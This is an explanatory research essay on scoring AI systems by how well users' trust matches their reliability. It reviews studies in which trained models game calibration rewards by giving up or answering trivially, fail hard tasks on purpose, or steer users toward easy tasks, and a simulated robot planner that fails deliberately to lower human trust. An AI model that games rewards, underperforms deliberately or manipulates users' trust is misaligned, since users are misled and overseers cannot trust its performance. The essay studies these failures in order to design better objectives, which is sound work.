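Across the 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the average reward is the system's accuracy minus k times the users' Brier score. The table shows this reward for three values of k, and also includes a system that tries on the easy tasks but deliberately fails all the hard ones.

| Outcome | k = 1/3 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative trust | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
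| Uniform trust | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Levelling down | 0.42 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Conforming | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Failing on hard tasks only | 0.435 | 0.405 | 0.315 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

At k = 1, informative trust beats every other outcome except steering. The always-wrong system drops from the best possible score to the bottom of the list, and conforming loses the advantage its high resolution gave it. The misleading label, which was "likely right" for all the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones, scores 0.50. At k = 3, the system scores higher by abandoning the hard tasks than by attempting them and reporting honestly, as expected from the two-thirds cut-off.

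Steering toward easy tasks improves the combined score for every weight k, because accuracy and the Brier score both improve when only easy tasks are left.

Informative trust also scores only slightly higher than uniform trust. The two have the same accuracy, so their scores differ only by k times the resolution, which is 0.04 at k = 1 and about 0.013 at k = 1/3. A small gain in accuracy can outweigh this difference. Suppose a rival system got 74 of the 100 tasks right and its users trusted it at 0.74 on every task. At k = 1, it would score 0.74², or about 0.55, beating the informative system's 0.53. But users who succeed alone 65 percent of the time would delegate everything to the rival and get 74 right answers, fewer than the 77.5 they would get with informative trust.

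### What the joint reward did in training

Damani and colleagues tested what happens without the reward for being right. They took a language model that had already learned to answer questions and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but an accuracy of 0.

They also built a small prediction game to compare the two scores. The model sees up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, then must predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With so few draws, it is usually far from certain. They trained two copies of the model with a reward for being right, adding the log score for one and the Brier score for the other. The log version gave the invalid answer almost every time, with an accuracy of 0 and again perfect calibration. The Brier version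 kept making predictions and was right 34.4 percent of the time, with an average absolute gap of 0.02 between its confidence and its success rate across ten bands of confidence. The game's instructions included the option of giving up, so the log version did not have to discover it.

The main experiments used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two texts. For training, Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the needed texts, so that some questions became much harder. The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were:

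| Training reward | Accuracy | Average gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Right answers and log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The joint reward almost eliminated the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with accuracy of 72.7 percent against 72.9 and a gap of 0.10 against 0.26. On HotpotQA the log version did slightly worse but showed no sign of giving up, although its reward contains the same loophole as in the game. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a model exploits the loophole depends on the data and the model's size.

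Most of the improvement in the Brier score, however, came from correcting general overconfidence. A model that was right 62.1 percent of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.621 would score about 0.235, which would account for most of the fall from 0.37 to 0.21. Only the remaining 0.025 or so reflects the model's ability to tell its better answers from its worse ones, which is what matters to a user deciding which answers to check.

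Another of their tests came close to producing uniform trust. They again started from a trained model and rewarded calibration alone, but this time training could change only how the model assessed and stated its confidence, not how it answered. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent and the gap was a respectable 0.08. But a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 53 percent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 percent. With the joint reward, the figure was 69 percent. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may reinforce each other, or that the trained model was a poor starting point.

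A model can also look well calibrated by accident. The model trained only for right answers states 85 to 100 percent confidence on almost anything, so its confidence roughly matched its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions that every model answered correctly about 90 percent of the time. On six question sets outside its training, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.46. Training with the joint reward reduced the gap to 0.21, which is still large, and the resulting model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

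Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned 1 point for a right answer, half a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. This amounts to a quiz with a single threshold, and it teaches a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above one half. That helps to explain why the gap was 0.31, even though accuracy was 62.1 percent, the same as with the joint reward.

### When models gave up

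Tan and colleagues looked for deliberate failure on realistic questions and found much more of it. With the Brier score or the log score as the only reward, a 3-billion-parameter model got fewer than one question in a thousand right on each of their four question sets. Some of its answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

Adding a reward for right answers had mixed effects, depending on the weight. On their version of HotpotQA, the easy questions come with both of the needed texts, the medium ones with one and the hard ones with neither. The same model's accuracy, in percent, was:

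| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Log score, weight 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Log score, weight 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

At k = 1 the model lost almost none of its right answers. At k = 2 it lost 16 percent of them on easy questions, 45 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the model choosing harder questions to fail on. The drop in percentage points was largest on medium questions, but the model had fewer right answers to lose on hard ones. The last row shows a practical fix for the log score. If the lowest confidence a model can state is 1/202, a weight of 1/ln 202 (about 0.19) closes the loophole.

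With the same weight of k = 2, accuracy on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, collapsed from 42.4 percent to almost zero. On BigMath, an easier set, accuracy hardly changed, even on the hardest third of the questions, where the model was right only about 32 percent of the time and would have gained by giving up. The arithmetic therefore shows when a model would gain by giving up, but not whether training will lead it to do so. The different slope for small changes may be part of the explanation.

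How often a model declines to answer gives more direct evidence. Before this training, a separate model with 4 billion parameters declined 27 percent of the hard HotpotQA questions. It declined 6 percent after training that rewarded only right answers, 53 percent after training with k = 2, and 25 percent with k = 1, which is close to the starting rate. Its accuracy on the same questions was 21.3 percent with the reward for right answers only, 18.9 percent at k = 1 and 13.8 percent at k = 2.

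The cautious reward, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, meets all the conditions but still did badly with the smaller of two models. On DeepMath-103K, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with it was right only 26 percent of the time, against 42 percent with the reward for right answers only and 41 percent with the Brier reward at k = 1. A weak incentive may have contributed, since at a reliability of 0.4 an honest attempt earns about 0.09 under the cautious reward and 0.16 under the Brier reward. The 4-billion-parameter model did not show the same weakness. On the same dataset, it was right 74 percent of the time with the cautious reward and 70 percent with the Brier reward.

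### Adding a margin for right answers

The best-effort condition requires only that the reward rise with reliability, however slightly. At k = 1 the expected reward is r², so on a task where the system has a 10 percent chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.01 more than giving up. It would earn 0.1 more if only right answers counted. The "safe" reward therefore gives the system very little reason to try on hard tasks.

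Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that this can matter a great deal for language models that search for information before answering. Search seems to make these models overconfident. On one question set, a model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.88 when it answered from memory and 0.95 after it was trained to search. To correct the overconfidence, they trained three models with the Brier reward at k = 1 and tested each on three question sets. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in eight of the nine comparisons, and in the worst case it was 22.3 percent instead of 43.1.

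Calibration in that worst case was excellent, with the average gap falling from 0.53 to 0.09. The Brier score was also 0.09, and the two numbers would match like this if the model almost always stated a confidence of 0 or 1. It would then have been sure of about 31 percent of its answers, most of them correct, and have given the rest a confidence near 0. A user could tell very well which answers to rely on, but there were only half as many good answers as before.

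Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking and blame it on right and wrong answers both earning 0 at zero confidence. Their alternative gives a right answer 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) and a wrong answer −β₂c², so at zero confidence a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. With this reward, accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in six of the nine comparisons and less than one percentage point lower in the other three. Calibration was worse than with k = 1 but better than with ordinary training. In the worst case above, accuracy was 45.5 percent and the gap was 0.30.

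Their figures also suggest that the theory is right about which outcome the k = 1 reward favours. That reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, and the models trained with the margin score higher on it than the models trained at k = 1 in seven of the nine comparisons. The problem seems to lie mostly in how training reaches the favoured outcome, and a clearer incentive to be right helps.

If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, adding the margin is like using a smaller k: the new reward is the weighted Brier reward with k = β/(1 + β), multiplied by a constant. So β = 1 corresponds to k = 1/2. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the reward is no longer proper, and for a true chance r, the best confidence to state is β₁r/(β₁r + β₂(1 − r)). With β₂ twice as large as β₁, a model that has an even chance of being right does best by stating one third. A designer who wants honest confidence should therefore keep the two equal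 or choose a k below 1. Xuan and colleagues also tried k = 1/3, which avoided the large losses of k = 1, though accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training in five of the nine comparisons.

All of these experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly short questions with clear right answers. A larger model might keep trying where a small one gave up, or it might find the loopholes more reliably.

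### From stated confidence to a user's trust

A system cannot choose its users' trust the way a model can choose its own confidence, and this changes the incentive. If a user's trust on a task is fixed at T, a right answer earns 1 − k + 2kT more than a wrong one. At k = 1 this is 2T, so the system gains less from being right when the user trusts it less, and gains nothing at zero trust.

Users of the conforming system give it zero trust on 75 of the 100 tasks. If their trust never changes and k = 1, the system earns an average of 0.20 per task whether it fails on all 75 or does its best on them, because each of the 47.5 extra right answers earns 1 for accuracy and loses 1 in the Brier score. Doing its best therefore earns more than conforming only if users notice the successes and raise their trust. With k = 1/3, each extra right answer earns two-thirds of a point even if trust stays at zero,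 so doing its best raises the system's average reward by about 0.32. This is a further reason to set k below 1, and it is a stronger reason when the objective scores trust than when it scores confidence.

Users may also interpret a stated confidence differently from what the system means. Suppose they move every stated number halfway towards 0.7, the system's overall success rate. If the system honestly states 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, their trust will be 0.8 and 0.6, and the joint reward falls from 0.53 to 0.52. The system can recover most of the loss by exaggerating. If it states 1 and 0.3, trust becomes 0.85 and 0.5, and the reward is almost 0.529. Exaggerating would lower a reward based on stated confidence, but a reward based on trust favours whatever statement produces the right belief. If some users discount the numbers and others take them literally, no single statement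 will give everyone the right belief, and the exaggeration will mislead the literal readers.

Some users hardly respond to warnings. The CRiDiT chatbot's standard warning, on its own, usually did not change an over-trusting user's trust. A model could state perfectly calibrated confidence to such users without making their trust more accurate, and scoring only its statements during training would not reveal this.

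Training on trust directly would require a measure of trust for every answer. Damani and colleagues generated 640,000 answers in their HotpotQA experiments, 32 for each of 20,000 questions. Asking people how much they trusted each one would be slow and expensive, so a developer would probably need a model to predict their reactions.

LACIE, a method that Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced in 2024, partly takes this approach. It trains a model as a speaker whose reward depends on how confident it seems to a listener. According to Tan and colleagues, this encouraged the model to decline to answer when it was unsure. The method scores the impression an answer makes, including its wording and tone, and not just a number at the end. But that impression depends on the listener, so if a developer uses a simulated listener that reacts differently from real users, the speaker will learn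 to calibrate the simulation's trust, and real users may still trust it too much or too little.

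## The view that the system should not be rewarded for moving its own standard

Rewarding correct answers as well as calibration removes most of the degenerate solutions, but steering still gets the highest score. A second view holds that the mistake is rewarding the system for changing the standard a designer uses to judge users' trust. On this view, the system should earn calibration credit only by changing what users believe. It could still become less reliable or refuse tasks, but doing so would not improve its calibration score.

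### Scoring trust against a record made in advance

The simplest version measures the system first. Before deployment, a developer runs it at full effort on a fixed set of tasks and records which answers are right. Later, the developer asks users how much they trust the system on those tasks, and computes the Brier score from their trust and the recorded outcomes. If the recorded reliability on a task is R₀, the expected score is

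(T − R₀)² + R₀(1 − R₀)

The second term is now a constant, so the system can improve the score only by bringing trust closer to R₀. This puts it in the position of a weather forecaster. For the 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the constant averages 0.17, and the scores change as follows:

| Outcome | Brier score, live outcomes | Brier score, recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Informative trust | 0.17 | 0.17 |
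| Uniform trust | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Levelling down | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Steering | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Conforming | 0.0225 | 0.50 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0.70 |

Informative trust now has the best score, and the always-wrong system has the worst. Steering does not improve the score, because users of the steering system still trust it at 0.9 on hard tasks, and those tasks are still in the record.

However, the record can go out of date. Suppose users have learned to trust the system at 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, and its reliability on easy tasks then drops to 0.5 without their noticing. Their score against the record is still 0.17, the best possible, although they now over-trust the system by 0.4 on half the tasks. If the system instead improves to 0.7 on hard tasks and users notice, their score worsens to 0.19. A designer therefore needs to reward accuracy separately and repeat the measurement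 from time to time.

The tasks change too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies how requests to a deployed language model differ from those in its training, and cites earlier work in which natural changes to reading passages cut comprehension performance by up to 70 percent. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) reports that users seem to explore at first and later settle on what has worked for them, and that some AI companies now test new models by replaying past conversations. Replay keeps the tasks current, but any steering by the old system also affects which tasks are replayed. If that system turned hard questions away, few of them will appear in the replayed conversations.

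Ideally, the record would reflect changes from outside the system and exclude those the system caused. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call these exogenous and endogenous shifts in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. An ageing population changes a hospital's mix of patients whatever software the hospital uses, while a triage system may change which patients arrive. It may not be possible to tell the two apart from usage logs alone, since a fall in hard questions looks the same whether users lost interest or the system discouraged them.

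Repeated measurement also gives the system an incentive to influence the next record. If it performs equally poorly on everything while the developer is measuring, a single trust level can match the resulting standard. A system that ignored future rewards would have no such incentive, but training a system to ignore them is hard.

### Learners that exploit the shifts they cause

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning algorithm benefits from changing its own inputs. A news recommender that aims to predict clicks can learn its readers' tastes, or it can drive away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict, which resembles steering.

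They built two small tests in which a learner should ignore such an opportunity. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers centred on zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. In the second, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so an agent trained to value only the present reward should defect.

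Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often gave up present reward for an easier future, even though each step was rewarded as before. A copy that happened to make its own future easier performed better at the next comparison, so the selection process kept it.

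Cooperation also persisted without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs with no population to select from. Because the agent usually repeated its previous move, it tended to be cooperating when rewards were high, and it credited the current move with the effect of the earlier one.

A company might try several versions of an assistant and keep the one whose users have the smallest trust gap. This selection favours a version that has moved its users towards easier tasks, even if training gives no version any credit for later tasks.

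In a simulated news service, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but readers' interests drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above about 60 percent, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable to exploit such shifts. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of any shift went to the next learner. This mostly worked in the two small tests but failed in the news simulation.

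### Blocking credit along a chosen path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the reward calculation itself. They call part of the environment "delicate" if a designer cannot easily specify what it should be like and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it on purpose. Their method works in four steps:

1. Draw a graph of what affects what, including the agent's action, the delicate part and the reward.
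2. Choose a default action or policy that the designer considers trustworthy.
3. Estimate what the delicate part would have been like under the default.
4. Calculate the reward for each possible action as if the delicate part had that value.

An agent has an incentive to control something only if its action can affect the reward through that thing. The fourth step removes that path, so the agent no longer has an incentive to change the delicate part.

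In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short one earns 10, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The modified agent values every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It therefore responds to changes in the delicate part but has no reason to cause them.

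Applied to trust calibration, the delicate parts are the system's reliability and the task mix. Let a be what the system does and d the default, which might be to answer every request as well as possible and never redirect anyone. The ordinary penalty on a task is (T(a) − R(a))², and the path-specific one is

(T(a) − R(d))²

averaged over the tasks that users would have brought under the default. Trust still depends on what the system actually does, so the belief channel stays open.

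Farquhar and colleagues propose estimating the default by simulating the default policy, using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or freezing that part at its present value. Scoring trust against a record made in advance amounts to the third method. To simulate the default policy, a designer could use a second copy of the system that answers every request at full effort, and a randomly chosen group of users whom the system never redirects. The designer could learn the average task mix under the default from that group, but not what any particular user would have asked. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which needs effects that experiments alone cannot identify beyond a single time step, so a designer has to add assumptions or use a simulation.

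They tested the method in a version of the same news simulation, treating readers' preferences as the delicate part. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. Some drift remained because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. The method removes the reward for changing the delicate part, but recommendations can still change it as a side effect, so the method is safe only if that part can withstand ordinary side effects.

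Some of these side effects are welcome in the case of trust. If users succeed alone 65 percent of the time and learn that the system is right on only half of the hard tasks, they will stop delegating those tasks, so honest information will have changed the mix of tasks the system receives. A rule that penalised every such change would discourage honest warnings, whereas a path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalises the change.

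The designer must keep steering from raising any part of the reward. If the system is also rewarded for accuracy on the tasks that reach it, steering still raises that reward from 0.7 to 0.9. If accuracy is instead measured over the default task mix, with tasks the system turned away counted as incorrect, steering lowers the reward to 0.45.

Leaving the user's beliefs open to the system's influence also needs defending, since Farquhar and colleagues give people's political beliefs as a typical delicate state. It can be defended because the question of how often the system is right has a correct answer, and the objective rewards only a user belief that matches it. The user's other beliefs and goals lack this protection unless the designer marks them as delicate too.

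### Stable and optimal forecasts

These methods work best when reliability under the default is well defined and doesn't depend on trust. But reliability may depend on trust even when the system always does its best. Users who trust an assistant may give it more information, for example, and so get better answers. Research on performative prediction addresses this situation by studying forecasts that affect what they forecast.

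The main theoretical difficulty comes from Perdomo, who proves that an algorithm can always find forecasts that pass a chosen list of calibration tests, however the forecasts affect events. He starts with an existing kind of algorithm that stays calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A world that merely reacts to forecasts can be no worse than this opponent. The final forecaster picks at random from the rules the algorithm used, and its calibration error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of observations.

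His example of the forecaster who hovers around one half shows how little this can be worth. In it, an announced probability p gives the event an actual probability of

p + 0.01 if p ≤ ½, and p − 0.01 if p > ½

No single announcement is correct, but the system can be right on average by tossing a coin to choose between ½ and ½ + a, where a is tiny. The event has probability 0.51 if the system announces ½ and 0.49 + a if it announces ½ + a, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both ½ + a/2.

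A more demanding test gives each forecast a weight c(p) and checks whether the weighted average of Y − p is close to zero. Here it equals

0.005 × [c(½) − c(½ + a)]

If c is continuous, so that nearly equal forecasts get nearly equal weights, this approaches zero as a shrinks. The forecaster can therefore come as close as we like to passing any continuous test. If a test instead treats ½ and ½ + a as separate groups, the error in each group is 0.01.

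Yet the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their squared error is about 0.25, against 0.01 for announcing 0 or 1.

The difference is which outcomes a designer uses to compare forecasts. Err(h; f) is the squared error of forecast h on the outcomes that follow when the forecaster announces f.

- A forecast f is stable if Err(f; f) ≤ Err(h; f) for every alternative h. No other forecast does better on the outcomes that f produced.
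- A forecast f is optimal if Err(f; f) ≤ Err(h; h) for every alternative h. No other forecast does better on the outcomes that it would itself produce.

In the example, a forecast of 0 would have an error of about 0.5 on the outcomes that follow an announcement of about ½, so the forecaster has no reason to switch. A forecaster that ignores its own influence compares forecasts only on the outcomes that followed its actual announcement, which is why it ends with a stable forecast. It does not account for the fact that announcing 0 would have changed the outcomes and reduced the error to 0.01.

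According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), most papers since 2020 focus on finding stable predictors, and finding optimal ones requires much stricter assumptions.

The objection is weaker for trust than it might seem, because one of Perdomo's two optimal forecasts is a degenerate solution. If the event is the system being right, announcing 0 produces a system that is almost always wrong and that nobody trusts, while announcing 1 produces one that is almost always right and that everyone trusts. Both have the same squared error, so rewarding the system for using its influence would bring back the first unless right answers also counted. The real loss is that a system that ignores its influence may stay near ½ when it could have reached 0.99. A planner that deliberately uses its influence could reach 0.99, but its objective would have to specify which outcomes are good.

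The size of the loss depends on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies forecasts that give a set of outcomes, with a guarantee that the set will usually contain the true one. The method needs data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², where L measures the strength of the forecasts' influence. That is about four times as much data at L = 0.5 as with no influence, and about a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method can provide the guarantee with sets small enough to be useful.

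### What proper scoring rules can secure

A designer might hope that a proper scoring rule would lead a system to report honestly even when its reports affect outcomes. Suppose that users trust whatever the system states, and that fuller information from trusting users makes its reliability 0.4 + 0.5T. The only self-consistent level of trust is 0.8, which produces a reliability of 0.8. The expected Brier score at trust T is

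R − 2RT + T² = 0.4 − 0.3T

The expected penalty falls steadily as trust rises. It is 0.16 at the honest level and 0.10 at T = 1, even though the system is right only 90 percent of the time at T = 1. A system that takes its influence into account therefore does best by claiming certainty.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule. In some situations, the only honest forecast does not get the best score, and under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. With the Brier score and linear influence, as here, the error in a forecast of a yes-or-no event can be as large as half the slope for slopes up to 0.5, so it can reach 25 percentage points at a slope of 0.5.

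For events with two outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the influence has a known limit, but the stakes become extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and prove that every such rule has this defect. No proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes. This limit applies to trust in an answer if "no answer" counts as a third outcome alongside right and wrong.

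They do get honest forecasts by holding the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast, then updating the probabilities and repeating. Regularly updating a record of reliability works the same way. If users in the example start with trust of 0.4, the first measured reliability is 0.6. As users adopt each new figure as their level of trust, the measured reliability rises to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775, approaching 0.8.

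This procedure produces honest forecasts, but it does not choose well when several forecasts would be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts the chance of a bank run, and whose readers withdraw their money if the prediction worries them. In their formula, predictions of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once readers had reacted. Repeated updating moves a prediction just below 60 percent down to 10, and one just above 60 percent up to 90. Trust could settle at a low or a high level in the same way, depending on where users started. The system isn't pursuing either result, which is a safety advantage, but users may be left with the worse one.

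*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a person who asks a forecaster what would happen under each possible action before choosing one. A single forecaster may have reason to misreport, because the forecast affects the choice. The paper proposes making several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what another loses. Applying this to trust would mean having other systems estimate the assistant's reliability as well, which is practical only if they know enough about the assistant.

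### Whether there is a standard to fix

Benk and Sokol raise a more basic objection: a developer can record a system's reliability only if there is a settled way to tell right answers from wrong ones. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail with a storm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was justified in trusting the tool's claim about distance, but that does little to establish whether taking its advice was a good decision.

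They argue that trust calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which the possible situations and their consequences are known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all their options, or even what they want, so nobody can judge whether a recommendation is correct. The system may also change the goals by which its user judges it. They add that experiments often hide this difficulty by turning an open-ended decision into a question with a known answer.

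Suppose the tool advises on 100 forks, and the path it recommends is shorter at 90 of them but sheltered at only 50. A hiker who wants shelter should trust it at 0.5. If the tool keeps emphasising speed until the hiker cares only about distance, its reliability, judged by what the hiker now wants, rises to 0.9, although its recommendations are the same. This is a third way to move the standard, besides changing performance or the task mix.

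A defender can treat the hiker's goals as another delicate state and judge the tool by the goals the hiker would have had under a default. The tool's reliability would then stay at 0.5, and it would get no reward for changing the goals. This is a good reply for a user who arrives with clear goals.

This view is weaker when people work out their preferences while deciding, as Benk and Sokol say they often do. They may then have no definite goals to hold fixed, and a default conversation would shape their preferences too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this with a set of reward functions Rθ, where θ is the person's current preferences and the AI's actions can change θ. The same event may then be good according to one θ and bad according to another. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence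 in such settings. Even with this notation, a designer still has to decide which version of the person's preferences counts.

The best reply to Benk and Sokol therefore accepts part of their conclusion. They reject trust calibration only as a general-purpose framework. A fixed standard is reasonable for checking a calculation, answering a factual question or comparing the lengths of two paths. But a designer should not use a trust-calibration score for advice about what to want, because that would mean treating a disputed judgment as a fact.

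### Whether the measured gap is real

Even where right answers exist, an apparent trust gap may come from how the two sides were measured. In the CRiDiT chatbot, for example, the system's own estimate always started at 0.925, while users' initial trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 0.658. Ding and colleagues report that all 15 sessions therefore began in under-trust.

The questionnaire used a scale from 1 to 7, which the program converted by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. A person's answers would have had to average about 6.6 to match 0.925. Someone who answered 6 to every question would have scored 0.83, which counted as under-trust. A few questions worked backwards, so that greater concern about privacy raised the trust score.

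The size of a gap also meant different things in different tasks. Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for legal work so that the chatbot would respond most readily there. But it responded least often on legal work, on 64 percent of steps, compared with 69 percent for hiring and 82 percent for financial work. They conclude that the gap may reflect incompatible measurements as much as a real mismatch.

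This is a serious problem for fixed-standard scoring, because the 0.925 was a fixed standard measured in advance. It was a general benchmark score, not a measure of performance on the tasks people brought to the chatbot. A system trained to close this gap would have learned to raise people's questionnaire answers, whether or not they had a realistic view of its performance.

Holding the standard fixed would not make the CRiDiT results conclusive either. Corrections during over-trust narrowed the gap between users' trust and the machine's estimate by raising the estimate. Had the estimate stayed fixed, the gap would have widened in the 3 cases where users' trust also rose. But that wider gap might have overstated the over-trust, since a corrected answer may deserve more trust. Without an independent measure of whether the answers improved, we can't tell from either calculation whether the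 corrections reduced over-trust.

The remedy is to measure users' trust and the system's reliability in the same units and on the same tasks. A designer could ask users how many of the next ten answers of a given kind they expect to be right, then compare that with the number that are. Ding and colleagues propose something close to this for their next version. They would base the chatbot's initial estimate on its performance on the relevant kind of task, or leave the state of calibration undefined until there is enough evidence. They would also include choices between options of independently known quality, so that picking the worse one shows a user error.

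A good test of trust needs tasks on which the quality of the chatbot's answers varies naturally, and someone who can tell which answers are right. Such tasks are hard to combine with the first study's design. To control exactly when the chatbot failed, the researchers chose tasks simple enough that its answers were adequate unless they planted a flaw.

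## The view that the joint result should be scored and trust treated as a means

A fixed standard requires a designer to measure trust and reliability on the same tasks, which is often difficult. Under a third view, the designer avoids this problem by scoring only what the person and the machine achieve together. Trust still matters because it affects when people step in, hand over a task or follow advice, but it is not scored separately. The system may raise or lower trust whenever that improves the joint result.

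The Royal Majesty's owners, for example, wanted the ship to avoid running aground, and well-calibrated trust was only a way to achieve that. The view also deals easily with the always-wrong system, since users who correctly refuse to rely on it gain nothing from it.

### A robot that plans around trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a planner for a robot arm that clears a table with a person. On the table are three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team earns these points:

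| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's general trust in the robot, θ, on a scale from 1 to 7, which does not appear in the table. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates it after seeing what the person does.

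To plan ahead, the robot needs to predict how trust changes and how it affects the person's choices. After an outcome e, such as a success with a bottle, the model draws the new level of trust from a normal distribution with mean

α_e·θ + β_e

where each kind of outcome has its own α and β. The person's choice depends on b, the probability they give to the robot succeeding with the object it is reaching for. This is trust in the sense used so far, and the model calculates it from θ separately for each type of object. The person lets the robot continue with probability

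S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If b is 0.5, the person lets the robot take a bottle 62 percent of the time but the glass only 5 percent of the time. If b rises to 0.9, the figures are 71 and 86 percent. Trust therefore makes little difference to what happens with a bottle and a great deal of difference with the glass.

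Chen and colleagues fitted the model to 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Success raised trust and failure lowered it, and trust fell most when it had been high. However, a model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it.

They then compared the planner with a robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. Both robots always succeeded. The planner began with the bottles and left the glass until last, after people had seen it succeed several times. In the online experiment, which had 201 usable participants, people working with the planner stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass. In the laboratory experiment, which had 20 participants and a real arm, nobody working with the planner stepped in for the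 can, and they stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass. Teams with the planner scored significantly more points in both experiments.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups in either experiment. The planner seems to have gained mostly by leaving the risky objects until people were ready to allow them. Because the robot never failed, more trust was always both more accurate and better for the joint result, so these experiments could not show what the planner does when the two conflict.

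### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues explored that question in simulation, with a robot that drops the glass 90 percent of the time. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. At first, the planner had the robot reach for the glass at the beginning of the task, when people were most likely to stop it.

They then let the robot fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The planner now had the robot start with the can to gauge the person's trust. If the person stepped in, their trust was already low, and the robot went on to the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust before reaching for the glass.

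Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points, but each percentage point added to the chance that the person takes over the glass is worth 0.078 points. The failures therefore raise the expected score if they increase that chance by more than about 12 percentage points. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, they would have to increase it by more than about 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a planner that maximized trust, so the most trusted robot is not always the most useful one. The difference doesn't show how much the deliberate failures contributed, because the two planners had different objectives. A better comparison would be between this policy and one from the same planner without the option of failing on purpose.

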